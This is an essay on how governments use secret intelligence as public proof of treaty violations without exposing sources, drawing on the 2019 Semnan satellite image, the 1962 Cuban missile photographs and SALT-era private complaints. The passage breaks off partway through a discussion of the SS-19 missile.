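# Using secret intelligence as public proof of treaty violations without losing the source

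## What evidence gives away about its source

Governments check whether other governments keep their promises, and much of this checking is secret. Satellites photograph missile bases, listening posts record radio traffic and telephone calls, radars follow test flights, and informants report from inside ministries and laboratories. Intelligence services use the term "sources and methods" for the people, devices and techniques that supply their information, as distinct from the information itself. Arms control negotiators use a narrower term, "national technical means", for the satellites, radars and listening posts that a state runs itself to check whether others keep an agreement. A state can use these without the other side's permission and without sending inspectors.

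A government that detects a treaty violation through secret intelligence often needs to convince others. It may want allies to join in sanctions, a legislature to fund a response, or an international body to vote. These audiences know the accuser has an interest in the outcome, so they ask for proof, and the proof comes from the secret source. Once the proof is public, the accused state can study it too and start working out how the accuser knew.

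### Why convincing proof is revealing

Outsiders find an accusation credible when it includes specifics such as a date, a place, someone's exact words or an object they can recognise. Those specifics also narrow the list of possible sources, and the accused state can narrow it further than anyone else because it knows its own affairs. Suppose a government publishes one sentence from a telephone call in which a general orders a banned test. Newspaper readers learn that the general gave the order, but he also knows which telephone he used, who was on the line and who else was in the room.

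The violator's response depends on which source he suspects. If he suspects a tap, he can change telephones or encrypt his calls, just as missile designers can encrypt telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground in flight. If he suspects a satellite, he can put a roof over the work or do it when no satellite is overhead. If he suspects a person, he looks for that person, who may face expulsion, prison or death.

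Releasing intelligence sometimes means losing the evidence as well as the source. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released photographs taken from drones. According to an account quoted in Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*, the release alerted Serbian leaders, who returned to the killing sites, destroyed the mass graves and scattered their contents.

### The photograph of 30 August 2019

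On 30 August 2019 President Donald Trump tweeted a picture of a launch pad at Iran's Imam Khomeini space centre, near Semnan, where a Safir rocket had blown up the day before. He was taunting Iran more than accusing it. His message denied any American part in the accident and wished Iran good luck in finding the cause. Although no treaty was at issue, the case is a useful example because amateurs then publicly analysed the picture as a foreign intelligence service would have done in private.

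The picture Trump tweeted came from his morning intelligence briefing. An aide photographed the printed page, and the flash is visible in the middle of the image. Langbroek (2019), in *Image from Trump tweet identified as imagery by USA 224*, thought a black box in the upper left corner probably hid the time, the satellite's name and its position. He and other hobbyists worked out all three within two days.

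Christiaan Triebert, an online researcher, used the shadows in the picture to estimate that it was taken between 9:00 and 10:00 Universal Time on 29 August. Michael Thompson then pointed out that USA 224, a classified American satellite, had passed over the site in that hour. He could tell because amateurs regularly track the satellite and share its orbit.

Langbroek used geometry to test whether USA 224 had taken the picture. The launch pad is a circle, and a circle seen at a slant looks like an ellipse. The ratio of the ellipse's short axis to its long axis equals the sine of the viewer's angle above the horizon. He measured the ellipse and got an angle of 46 degrees, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.72. Orbital data two and a half days old put USA 224 almost directly over the pad at 9:43:47 and, 34 seconds later, at 46 degrees above the horizon to the south, which fits a picture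 that looks north. The satellite was then 283 km up and 385 km from the pad along the line of sight.

A separate measurement of one mast's shadow against the access road gave a time of 9:46:25, two minutes off and within Langbroek's margin of error. One reader objected that the aide might have tilted the camera, which would distort the ellipse. Langbroek conceded the point but thought the error was small, because the picture was evenly sharp and closely matched a computer simulation of the view from USA 224, a match he called "perfect, basically" (Boise State Public Radio, 2019).

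That left the question of how good the satellite's camera was. Light spreads slightly as it passes through any telescope, so two points that lie close enough together merge into one. For a perfect telescope the smallest separation it can show is

resolution = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / mirror diameter

Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 micrometres. With Langbroek's distance of 385 km and a mirror 2.4 metres across, the formula gives 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 385,000 / 2.4 = 0.108 metres, or about 11 cm. If the satellite had looked straight down from 283 km, the result would have been about 8 cm.

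An analyst who can distinguish details 11 cm apart in the picture, and knows the distance, can also use the formula in reverse to infer a mirror at least 2.4 metres across. The mirror could be larger, because haze, the electronics and, in this case, photographing a curling print with a second camera can only make the picture worse.

In this case, though, observers already had a figure for the size of the mirror. Langbroek treated 2.4 metres as known. Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad* reported only that satellites of this type, the KH-11, "are believed to carry" mirrors of that size, the same as the Hubble telescope's. Observers had lacked a recent, official sample of what the whole system could do, and the photograph surprised people who study such images for a living. Melissa Hanham, a satellite imagery specialist, at first did not believe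 that a satellite had taken it. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute thought a drone might have taken it.

Yahoo News' *More than two years after Trump tweeted a classified image of Iran* (2021) reports that former officials disagreed about how much damage the release did, and even about how secret the picture had been. One, from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the satellites, put the damage in the "billions" and said the office lost confidence in its ability to catch things it would otherwise have caught. Others said they saw no change and that the office objects to every release. Lewis, who generally favours openness, said Iran had since made its launches harder to analyse from above, but he could not separate the effect of the tweet from the effect of public scrutiny by analysts like himself. Outsiders probably cannot say more than that, because a source leaves no record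 of what it misses.

The gain is easier to judge, and it was small because commercial satellites had already photographed smoke rising from the pad. The American broadcaster NPR had reported the failure with those images a day before the tweet, according to MPR News' *President Trump tweets sensitive surveillance image of Iran* (2019).

### From silence to full publication

A government's options range from publishing the original intelligence to saying nothing, which protects the source but leaves the violation unchallenged. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they kept quiet. A government may also stay silent to protect the rule that was broken. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that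 each publicised violation raises the known rate of cheating, which can weaken the rule the accuser hopes to defend.

The next step up is a private complaint to the accused, which gives them a chance to explain or stop without losing face. The complaint need not include the evidence, but the accused learns that someone has noticed, and there is no outside pressure on them.

Accusing in public without proof brings some pressure but damages the accuser's credibility. Carnegie and Carson point out in an early draft of their book's theory chapter that the accuser almost always has a stake in the outcome, and that an audience without details may reasonably suspect manipulation. Showing the evidence privately to allies addresses only the allies' doubts, and an accuser seldom needs the votes of the governments it trusts with raw intelligence. On the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency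 (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with the material but still need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia.

Inspectors offer a way to reach those other governments. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) describes national intelligence agencies and international inspectors as complementary, because the agencies are better at finding the first traces of hidden activity, while the inspectors have the standing to visit a site and confirm or disprove the charge. If the inspectors find something, they can report what they saw without mentioning the tip that sent them there.

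The main proposal in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) is for states to give sensitive intelligence to an international body with secure storage, restricted access and a reputation for impartiality. The body can then test the material and publish only its conclusions. It doesn't have to be leakproof. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation expected a few states skilled in cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but the arrangement was still useful because it kept everyone else out. The paper reports that governments shared more once the IAEA had strengthened its protections. It also identifies a drawback, which is that the state that owns the intelligence decides which suspects the inspectors hear about.

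The government can instead publish sanitised evidence, with whatever would reveal the source removed or degraded. Langbroek writes that before 2019 American officials released either commercial satellite pictures or deliberately blurred ones of their own. In *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* (Brumfiel 2022), Robert Cardillo, who ran the agency that analyses US satellite imagery from 2014 to 2019, says he often suggested using a lower-resolution commercial image instead. This works well when a commercial satellite has photographed the same thing. When none has, or when the source is a tap or a person, the government has to cut details from the evidence, which Carnegie and Carson think usually spoils it. A court or an inspector may need the missing details, and everyone else has to take the accuser's word for what was removed.

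### Weighing belief against future collection

Disclosure is worthwhile if the gain from being believed, multiplied by the chance that the evidence will persuade, exceeds the value of what the source would have gone on to collect, multiplied by the chance that disclosure ends that collection. Carnegie and Carson call these "incrimination benefits" and "adaptation costs", and a government faces a disclosure dilemma only when both are substantial.

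In this invented example, being believed is worth 100 points. The chances below are also made up, and the last three columns give the net value of each choice for a source worth 20, 100 or 300 points.

| Choice | Chance of being believed | Chance of losing the source | Source worth 20 | Source worth 100 | Source worth 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert without proof | 20% | 5% | 19 | 15 | 5 |
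| Publish a sanitised version | 50% | 20% | 46 | 30 | −10 |
| Publish the original | 80% | 70% | 66 | 10 | −130 |

With these numbers, the government should publish the original if the source is worth less than 60 points, a sanitised version if it is worth between 60 and 200, and an accusation without evidence if it is worth between 200 and 400. Above 400, it should say nothing. The violation and the strength of the evidence are the same in every case. When a government makes a serious accusation and refuses to support it, outsiders may conclude that it has no evidence, when it may have a source too valuable to risk.

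No government can fill in such a table with confidence, as the quarrel over the 2019 photograph suggests, but some cases are easy to judge. Disclosure does little harm if the accused already knows about the method, if a leak or a new technology is about to expose it anyway, or if the accused cannot respond. For example, a state may learn that satellites are watching its nuclear plant but lack the money to move the plant underground. The harm also changes over time. Cardillo saw the secrecy around satellite pictures loosen over his career as commercial ones improved. Even so, he was sure that other countries had studied the one Trump posted. If President Putin had posted a Russian satellite picture, he said, the United States would have set up a task force to learn all it could from the image.

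### How much monitoring an agreement can bear

The conflict between proving a violation and protecting the source begins before anyone cheats, when two states decide how closely each may watch the other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and a state that wants to be sure it does not. To deter cheating, monitoring must provide a minimum probability of detection, which rises with the speed at which the first state could arm and the advantage it would gain. For example, a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none.

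But monitors also learn things they were not sent to find. With enough access, the monitoring state learns so much about its partner's weaknesses that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If verifying compliance requires that much access, no agreement is possible. Iraq in the 1990s is an example. The office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected, at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors even though he had suspended the programmes by 1996, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

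States can sometimes avoid the problem by designing monitoring that reveals only what a treaty requires. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a missile plant that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but reveal nothing about the design of permitted missiles. More often, states avoided the problem by limiting only what they could count from outside. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making possible the first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, after similar talks failed in 1964.

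An agreement of that kind relies entirely on national technical means for verification, which makes it riskier to prove a violation in public. If the accused learns enough from the proof to hide its next violation, the accuser could lose its source, and the probability of detection could fall below the minimum needed to enforce the agreement.

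## Cuba, 1962: showing the U-2 photographs to allies, the press and the United Nations

In October 1962 the United States accused the Soviet Union of secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and published spy plane photographs as proof. *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972) gives an insider's account of how the photographs were released. Sherman Kent chaired the Board of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and personally showed the photographs to the French president. He wrote for the agency's classified journal and drew largely on memos from the time, so he records reactions that a public history would probably have missed.

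The missiles broke no arms control treaty, because none covered them. The United States instead accused Soviet leaders of giving false assurances. The Soviet news agency TASS had announced on 11 September that the Soviet Union had no need to put missiles in Cuba, and on 18 October the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, denied to President John F. Kennedy in person that it was doing so. American diplomats also argued that the deployment was a threat of the kind the United Nations Charter forbids. The photographs could not settle that legal argument and only had to show that the missiles were there. In a treaty dispute, the accuser often has to prove something more detailed, such as a missile's range.

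### The flight and the week of secrecy

Early on Sunday 14 October, Major Richard Heyser flew north across western Cuba in a U-2, a spy plane that could reach about 70,000 feet. In six minutes he took 928 pictures of a strip 75 miles wide. The sharpest had a resolution of about three feet, more than eight times coarser than the theoretical limit for the satellite that photographed Semnan in 2019.

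Copies of the film reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington just before 10:00 the next morning. By 16:00 the photointerpreters were almost certain that they had found large surface-to-surface missiles. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, heard at about 21:00. He let the president sleep and gave the interpreters the night to check their work.

Kennedy and his advisers then debated for five days before choosing a naval blockade, which they gave the milder name "quarantine", to stop further shipments of offensive weapons. Only a few score senior officials in the executive branch knew what was going on. *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* (McAuliffe, 1992) lists a special channel, codenamed PSALM, for anything about the missiles.

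This secrecy was meant to protect a plan more than a source. Kennedy did not want the Soviet Union to learn that he knew about the missiles until he was ready to act, and he wanted allies to hear his decision before adversaries did. Neither reason would apply after he announced the quarantine at 19:00 Washington time on Monday 22 October.

### Briefing four leaders in a day

On the day of the speech, American envoys called on the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. Each brought a letter from Kennedy, a set of photographs and a CIA officer to explain them. Some senior CIA officials doubted that photographs would convince anyone and asked the briefers to write down how each audience reacted.

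Prime Minister Harold Macmillan saw the pictures in London soon after midday and spent only a few seconds on them. He told the CIA's Chester Cooper that if Kennedy was convinced, that "was good enough for him". He was less sure of the policy, and wondered aloud whether Kennedy should have confronted the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in private and given him an ultimatum. Macmillan's private secretary, Philip de Zulueta, pressed Cooper to make the evidence as convincing as possible to the British public.

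In Paris, Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, met President Charles de Gaulle while Kent waited outside. De Gaulle said he needed no evidence, since Kennedy would not have sent a man of Acheson's standing to misinform him, but Acheson persuaded him to look anyway. Kent despaired when he saw the thick lenses de Gaulle wore after cataract surgery, because everything he had brought was visual. But de Gaulle immediately recognised the map symbol for anti-aircraft missiles and used a reading glass to study the fighters on a Cuban airfield. Kent told him how many missile sites the CIA had confirmed, how soon it thought they could fire and how powerful their warheads would be. He also said the agency had not positively identified any warheads in Cuba but thought they were very probably there.

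Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who saw the pictures in Bonn that evening, said he was not at all surprised and asked whether the missiles were "warm or cold", meaning how ready they were to fire. Only the Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, seems to have doubted the evidence at first. During the briefing he wrote himself a note about how to present proof to the United Nations or the Organization of American States, then tore it up and dropped it on the floor. The CIA's William Tidwell collected the pieces. The Americans left thinking the photographs had reassured him.

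That same evening, to their surprise, Diefenbaker told the Canadian parliament that only an independent inspection could give the world the facts. He proposed a team from the eight unaligned members of an international disarmament committee. The next day he said that he had not meant to question Kennedy's account and wanted inspectors ready in case the Soviet Union denied the missiles or used its veto. Kent thought the torn note showed that Diefenbaker had had doubts and that the photographs had removed them. Diefenbaker's proposal suggests that, even with his own doubts gone, he did not expect American photographs to convince countries outside the alliance.

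### Different rules for each audience

Washington told its briefers how much they could show, and the rules grew stricter as the audience widened.

| Audience | What it could see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the four allies, 22 October | Photographs, with a CIA officer to explain them | Secrecy until Kennedy spoke |
| NATO council in Paris, 22 October | A prepared text and an unclassified map of the missiles' range | No photographs |
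| British television, 23 October | Photographs of "typical" sites | No locations and no count of the sites |
| French press, 24 October | About half of the photographs, inside the American embassy | No place names, locations or numbers, and no copying |

The rules for the press lasted less than a day. On the morning after Kennedy's speech, almost all British newspapers doubted his claim, and some brought up past American intelligence failures over Cuba. The embassy in London wanted the photographs on television that night. Cooper asked his headquarters for permission, and they agreed, subject to the conditions in the table. He and the embassy staff then reasoned that pictures shown on television were public anyway, so they also gave sanitised copies to the newspapers. Cooper told headquarters at his first opportunity, after 21:00.

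The journalist Elie Abel instead credited Kennedy with the decision, writing that the president went through the photographs with the British ambassador in Washington that Tuesday evening and decided to publish them the next day. Kent points out that British television had shown them on Tuesday night and that the London papers were full of them by Wednesday morning. On that timing, Cooper and a few diplomats in London had already made the decision.

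Kent had spent part of Tuesday preparing for the French press under the stricter rules. He cut the headings off the prints, removed the small maps that showed where each site lay and blotted out locations and numbers. On Wednesday, a newspaper arrived with his breakfast with one of the photographs across its front page. A Paris morning paper had printed another that he had no authority even to show to French reporters. Forty minutes before the press conference, he telephoned Washington and got permission to hand out copies. An embassy employee taped four prints to the floor and photographed them with an ordinary camera, by window light and without a tripod. Kent doubted that France's best photointerpreter could have made sense of the copies.

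Some of these restrictions seem to have protected little. Soviet officers would have recognised their own launch sites without captions, so removing the place names mainly hid the locations from newspaper readers and made the evidence less convincing. After the British release, reporters muttered about forgery and doubted that the landscape was Cuban. A senior British intelligence officer asked the Americans for exact locations and a picture of a missile, even one under canvas.

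The Americans had a better reason to withhold the number of sites, since Moscow would have learned from a total whether they had missed any. They also refused to give the aircraft's altitude, which would have helped an analyst judge the camera from its pictures. The copies were also poor. Kent estimated that television alone had removed at least half of the prints' definition, so the public had little chance of learning how good the camera was.

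### Stevenson at the Security Council

Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had used a photograph there before to support a false story. On 15 April 1961, shortly before the American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs, bombers struck three Cuban airfields. Cuba blamed the United States. Feron reported in the *New York Times* that the American delegation denied it and said the pilots had defected from the Cuban air force. Stevenson held up a picture of one of the aircraft and pointed out its Cuban markings.

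According to *A Deniability Debacle*, the defection was a CIA cover story that Stevenson repeated without knowing it was one. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the operation cites a military log in which the "purported defection" went off on schedule along with the air strikes. Reporters had doubts within a day. Kenworthy (1961), in *U.S. Avoiding Questions On Cuba Bombing Details*, asked how an exile leader in New York could have known of the raid in advance if Cuban pilots had decided on it only days before. The photograph did not need doctoring because the deception was in the aircraft's paint and in what the CIA had let Stevenson believe about the plane.

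On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson faced the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, who was also chairing the Security Council that month. Stevenson showed the photographs late in his address (Stevenson, 1962, *UN Security Council Address on Soviet Missiles in Cuba*). He began by offering to show them to any member who still had doubts, and remarked that neither Khrushchev nor Zorin had yet denied that the missiles were in Cuba. Zorin replied that the Americans had no proof. Stevenson asked him to answer yes or no. Zorin said he was not in an American court and refused to answer, and Stevenson had an easel set up at the back of the room.

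One set of Stevenson's exhibits let a layman compare three photographs of the same ground near San Cristóbal. In late August it was open country. One day in the week before he spoke, it had some tents, vehicles and new roads. Twenty-four hours later, Stevenson said, there were seven missile trailers, four launchers and tents for four or five hundred men. He told the Council that the missiles had a range of 1,000 miles and were identical to those the Soviet Union had shown in Moscow parades. Another set showed concrete launch pads for longer-range missiles under construction near Guanajay. He pointed out a building that might be meant for nuclear warheads, but said no warheads were visible yet.

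Stevenson named the places and showed maps of their locations, two days after Washington had insisted on removing that information for British television. He did not say how many sites there were, and said he had shown only a fragment of the whole. After the meeting, delegates could study the pictures in another room, where an aide would explain them in as much detail as they wanted.

Stevenson also had to explain why Kennedy had not raised the evidence with Gromyko in private. He answered that the United States was still assembling the evidence and perhaps wanted to see how far a Soviet official would go in deceiving it. He had argued earlier that a warning followed by a debate would have given the Soviet Union time to finish the sites and then veto any resolution.

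Zorin called the photographs fakes and reminded the Council of 1961. "One who has lied once will not be believed a second time," he said, according to Time's *Until Hell Freezes Over*. Stevenson replied that if the Soviet Union would ask Cuba to admit a United Nations team, the Americans could direct it to the right places very quickly, an answer that did not depend on his own reputation.

It isn't clear how many delegates Stevenson persuaded. That night Zorin (1962), in *Telegram from the Soviet representative to the United Nations, Valerian Zorin*, assured Moscow that Stevenson had won no support from other members. Zorin had reason to report a success, and he left out the offer of inspection. But he also recorded that Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) and Ghana proposed suspending the meeting so that talks could begin. By his account, the Council agreed without voting on any resolution,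 so its members never had to say whether they believed the photographs.

The photographs helped hold the support of allies and the public while the two governments bargained. Khrushchev already knew where his missiles were, and he removed them under the threat of attack and in return for concessions. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, describes these concessions as a public pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to dismantle American missiles in Turkey. The Digital Journalist's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* gives the photographs too much credit when it says that presenting them compelled the Soviets to back down. It also traces the phrase "Adlai Stevenson moment" to the presentation, which became famous. Commentators revived the phrase when Colin Powell presented intelligence on Iraq in 2003.

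### Why people believed the pictures

According to Kent, the leaders believed the Americans because they trusted Kennedy and his envoys. Macmillan barely looked at the photographs, and de Gaulle had to be persuaded to look. The NATO council is stronger evidence of this trust, because its members saw no photographs and only heard Acheson read a text. They asked about the missiles' performance and readiness, but nobody asked how the Americans knew or suggested that the story might be untrue.

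Kennedy had to take the interpretation on trust too. His brother Robert, the attorney general, thought one missile site looked like a field cleared for a farm or the start of a basement. Kent doubts that an untrained viewer could have recognized what looked like a big tent as the air-conditioned shelter where crews checked the missiles. The interpreters had sharper film and viewed the images in pairs to see the ground in three dimensions. They also measured objects and compared them with others they had already identified. When Kennedy asked whether they were sure, their director, Arthur Lundahl, said he was as sure as a photointerpreter could be of anything.

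People who saw the pictures on television or in newspapers could judge far less. Kent argues that they believed the pictures anyway, because disbelief never caused "the slightest political ripple". That is weak evidence, since someone who doubted the pictures had little occasion to say so. His stronger point is that critics mostly objected to the risks of Kennedy's policy and did not dispute the facts.

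Trust does not explain why the photographs convinced people who began as sceptics. Hugh Gaitskell, who led Britain's opposition, had feared that Kennedy was passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons. Cooper showed him the photographs on 23 October, and he admitted that he had been wrong. He still argued that the Soviet missiles in Cuba resembled the American ones in Turkey, and the photographs did not settle whether the Soviet Union had any less right to put missiles in Cuba than the United States had to put them in Turkey.

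André Fontaine of *Le Monde* had written an unsigned front-page column pointing out that American intelligence services sometimes made mistakes. When Kent met him on 24 October, he began by admitting that neither of them could tell from the pictures that the landscape was Cuban or that the weapons were what the CIA called them. If Fontaine suspected a forgery, Kent said, they could stop there. Fontaine told him to go on. Fidel Castro had complained in a speech the day before that American aircraft were violating Cuban airspace, and Fontaine took this as proof that the Americans had been photographing the island. In his next article, he grudgingly accepted that the missiles were there, citing Castro's complaint and the fact that the British government and British journalists believed the photographs.

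Castro was a good witness because he had no wish to help the United States. His complaint established only that American planes had flown over Cuba, but that was the part Fontaine could not check himself. For the rest, Fontaine relied on the British, who had examined the evidence separately. British intelligence officers had seen the photographs on the morning of 23 October, and a team from the Air Ministry studied them more closely that afternoon. Their second opinion had some value to outsiders, even though Britain was a close American ally.

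The interpreters were right about the missiles but less reliable on other questions. Michael Dobbs, who went through thousands of the original photographs decades later, describes the interpreters' mistakes in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*. They thought the nuclear warheads for the medium-range missiles were probably near the port of Mariel. The warheads were about 20 miles away at Bejucal, a site the interpreters had seen in photographs and dismissed because it had only one fence. They also noticed six odd-looking vans there but did not realise that these carried warheads. A journalist or a foreign leader could not have caught this mistake or confirmed the correct finding about the missiles. The mistake did no damage in public because Stevenson had claimed only that the photographs showed missiles and launch sites.

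### What the release cost

The United States lost little by admitting that a U-2 had photographed Cuba. The Soviet Union had shot one down over Soviet territory in 1960 and captured the pilot, so the aircraft and its purpose were already public. Soviet air defence crews presumably knew roughly the altitude that Kent would not give Fontaine. In Carnegie and Carson's terms, the adaptation costs were low. The Kennedy administration would not, however, admit that its photographic satellites existed.

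The photographs also drew attention away from a source whom the Soviet Union could arrest. McAuliffe writes that many of the CIA's assessments of the missile threat used material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. Stevenson did not need Penkovsky's material to justify identifying the missiles, because the Moscow parades gave a public reason that anyone with pictures of them could check.

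The Americans faced an awkward question about why they had found the missiles so late. Holland attributes the delay to a gap in photographic coverage, which a government would not want to discuss because doing so would tell an adversary when nobody was watching. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* records that officials meeting with Kennedy on 23 October agreed on a different explanation, the speed of the construction work. Two days later, Stevenson emphasized this speed when he presented his exhibits.

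Also on 23 October, Kennedy approved about six low-level flights over Cuba to obtain "still more persuasive photography", according to a JFK Library record. Navy jets crossed one of the missile sites at about 1,000 feet that day and took far clearer pictures than the U-2 had. Soviet troops could see and hear the jets, so publishing the pictures would have revealed little to Moscow about how the Americans got them. According to Dobbs, pilots flew more than 100 of these missions over the next few days, and the flights continued until mid-November to check that the missiles were leaving.

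## Suspected violations in the strategic arms talks, 1969 to 1991: raising them in private

Seven years after the Cuban crisis, the United States still did not admit that it photographed the Soviet Union from space, although satellites had become its main way of counting Soviet missiles. In 1968 an American intelligence report stated without qualification that the Soviet Union had set up no new complexes of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the past year. A CIA history quoted in The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* attributes this confidence to satellite film, which would have shown any new complex.

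The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. American officials expected to check any agreement using satellite photographs they would not admit to taking, so they had to work out how to use those photographs to accuse the Soviet Union of a violation.

### Planning an accusation without admitting the satellites

The State Department wanted to settle the matter with Moscow before the talks began. In September 1968 it proposed letting the Soviets know that the United States would give up on-site inspection and depend on satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office's *State Department Proposal for Handling the Subject of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1969) summarises the proposal. An undated paper in the same office's 1969 files, *Possible Consequences for Intelligence Capabilities of Revealing Detection of a Violation*, also assumed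 a private understanding about satellites.

Such an understanding would not bind anyone else. In about 1970 a consultant to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) read two feet of classified reports on the talks and wrote down his impressions. He rejected a comparison, then popular in Washington, between satellites and the atomic bomb, whose existence the United States had made public while keeping the details secret. Nobody could interfere with American bombs by objecting to them, but countries under a satellite's path could protest against overflight and espionage, and he thought they would have a solid case. He suspected that the Soviet Union might be keeping silent about American satellites to draw out an admission that other governments would then attack.

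He also doubted that officials could stop after one disclosure. Agencies would want to use the pictures more conveniently, contractors would want credit for their cameras, and national security would be the only reason to keep quiet. Staff at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) had similar priorities. *Executive Committee Consideration of SALT on Thursday, August 7* (1969), an NRO memo to the office's director, said the only issue for the office was what the talks meant for the security of its satellites.

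In May 1969 NASA proposed an additional satellite, publicly acknowledged and built only to check the treaty. If a secret satellite found a violation, the United States could challenge the Soviet Union on the basis of the open one. A CIA account lists as one advantage that the United States would not have to reveal the secret programme's existence or sophistication. The plan would work only if the open satellite's camera could show the violation, as with the later practice of releasing commercial pictures in place of classified ones. Soviet officials might also have wondered how the satellite's operators knew where to look. The administration rejected the proposal.

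The NRO's consultant questioned what an accusation would achieve. The planning papers implied that the United States could answer a violation by leaving the treaty, which he called "an almost empty threat" because a government that had spent years securing an agreement would not give it up easily. He cited the cease-fire of August 1970 between Israel and Egypt. The United States had hard evidence that the terms had been broken but decided not to derail the peace negotiations. A government that will not act on its proof gains little by publishing it, so it has more reason to raise the violation in private.

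### What the 1972 agreements protected

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements, neither of which provided for inspectors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country to two missile defense sites, and the five-year Interim Agreement limited launchers for long-range missiles.

Article XII of the ABM Treaty allowed each side to verify compliance using the national technical means "at its disposal", consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. Neither side could interfere with means the other used in this way, or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. The article exempted existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could therefore continue, but a new roof put up to hide a missile site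 would break the rule. The Interim Agreement contained a similar ban on concealment.

Neither agreement defined "national technical means". The vague phrase let both governments protect their satellites without mentioning them, but it left some uncertainty about what it covered. The Americans had planned to read a statement into the record that the article would not require changes in current practices. The Soviet delegation first agreed to stay silent, then announced on 2 February 1972 that it would respond by calling the article adequate as it stood. In response, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree that existing practices were legal, while the CIA and the State Department preferred no formal statement. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, recorded the worry that without a statement the Soviets might later challenge satellites, or American listening posts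 in other countries.

The secrecy continued after the signing. A draft of the letter that was to accompany the agreements explained that non-interference meant, for example, that the Soviets would not use anti-satellite weapons against American satellites in orbit. According to a chronology in the files of the National Reconnaissance Office, officials cut the passage in June 1972 at the Joint Chiefs' request. Newspapers were already speculating about the satellites, but the government would not say officially that the treaty protected them, and debate over whether to acknowledge their existence went on for years.

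### Complaints before the Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet delegates discussed suspected violations. The commission's 1973 regulations kept its proceedings private unless both sides agreed to publish them. American intelligence officials first compared what they had seen with the text of the agreement. A National Security Council working group then made a recommendation to the president, who decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow.

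Raising suspected violations in private suited evidence from satellites. An American delegate could describe new construction at a missile field without showing a picture, and his Soviet counterpart would know roughly how the Americans had seen it. The privacy kept the evidence from newspapers and third countries.

In February 1978 the State Department gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a report on the complaints. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, quotes the report in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) and disputes many of its conclusions.

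One complaint concerned new Soviet silos. The Interim Agreement banned starting any new fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. In 1973 the Americans found the Soviets building about 150 extra silos at missile fields along the Trans-Siberian Railway. The silos were cylindrical, with doors that could be blown off and suspension equipment like a launcher's. The Soviets said they were hardened launch control facilities, which the rules allowed. After further discussions in 1975 and 1976 and another review of the intelligence, the United States dropped the complaint in early 1977 because the silos "are currently used as launch control facilities".

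The Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that Moscow would try to sneak in 150 missiles where American surveillance was bound to find them. But it objected that the State Department had not said whether the Soviets had dismantled their old control facilities. If the old ones still worked, the new silos might be free for another use. The American finding covered only how the silos were being used at the time.

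The Soviet Union could have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it retired an older launcher for each extra one. By 1976 it was due to have dismantled 51 launchers but was late with 41. Before the Americans could complain, the Soviet delegation acknowledged the delay in the commission and predicted that the work would finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with missile launchers begin sea trials until then. The State Department reported that the Soviets had met both conditions. It still saw "minor procedural discrepancies" at some sites, but none of the old launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly.

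The two sides agreed on the facts about the SS-19 missile but not on the rule. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy" because the Soviets had refused to accept a definition. The American delegation stated unilaterally that it would count any missile significantly larger than the largest light ICBM in service as heavy. The largest was the Soviet SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres. In early 1975 the Americans established that the Soviets were replacing it with the SS-19, at about 100 cubic metres.

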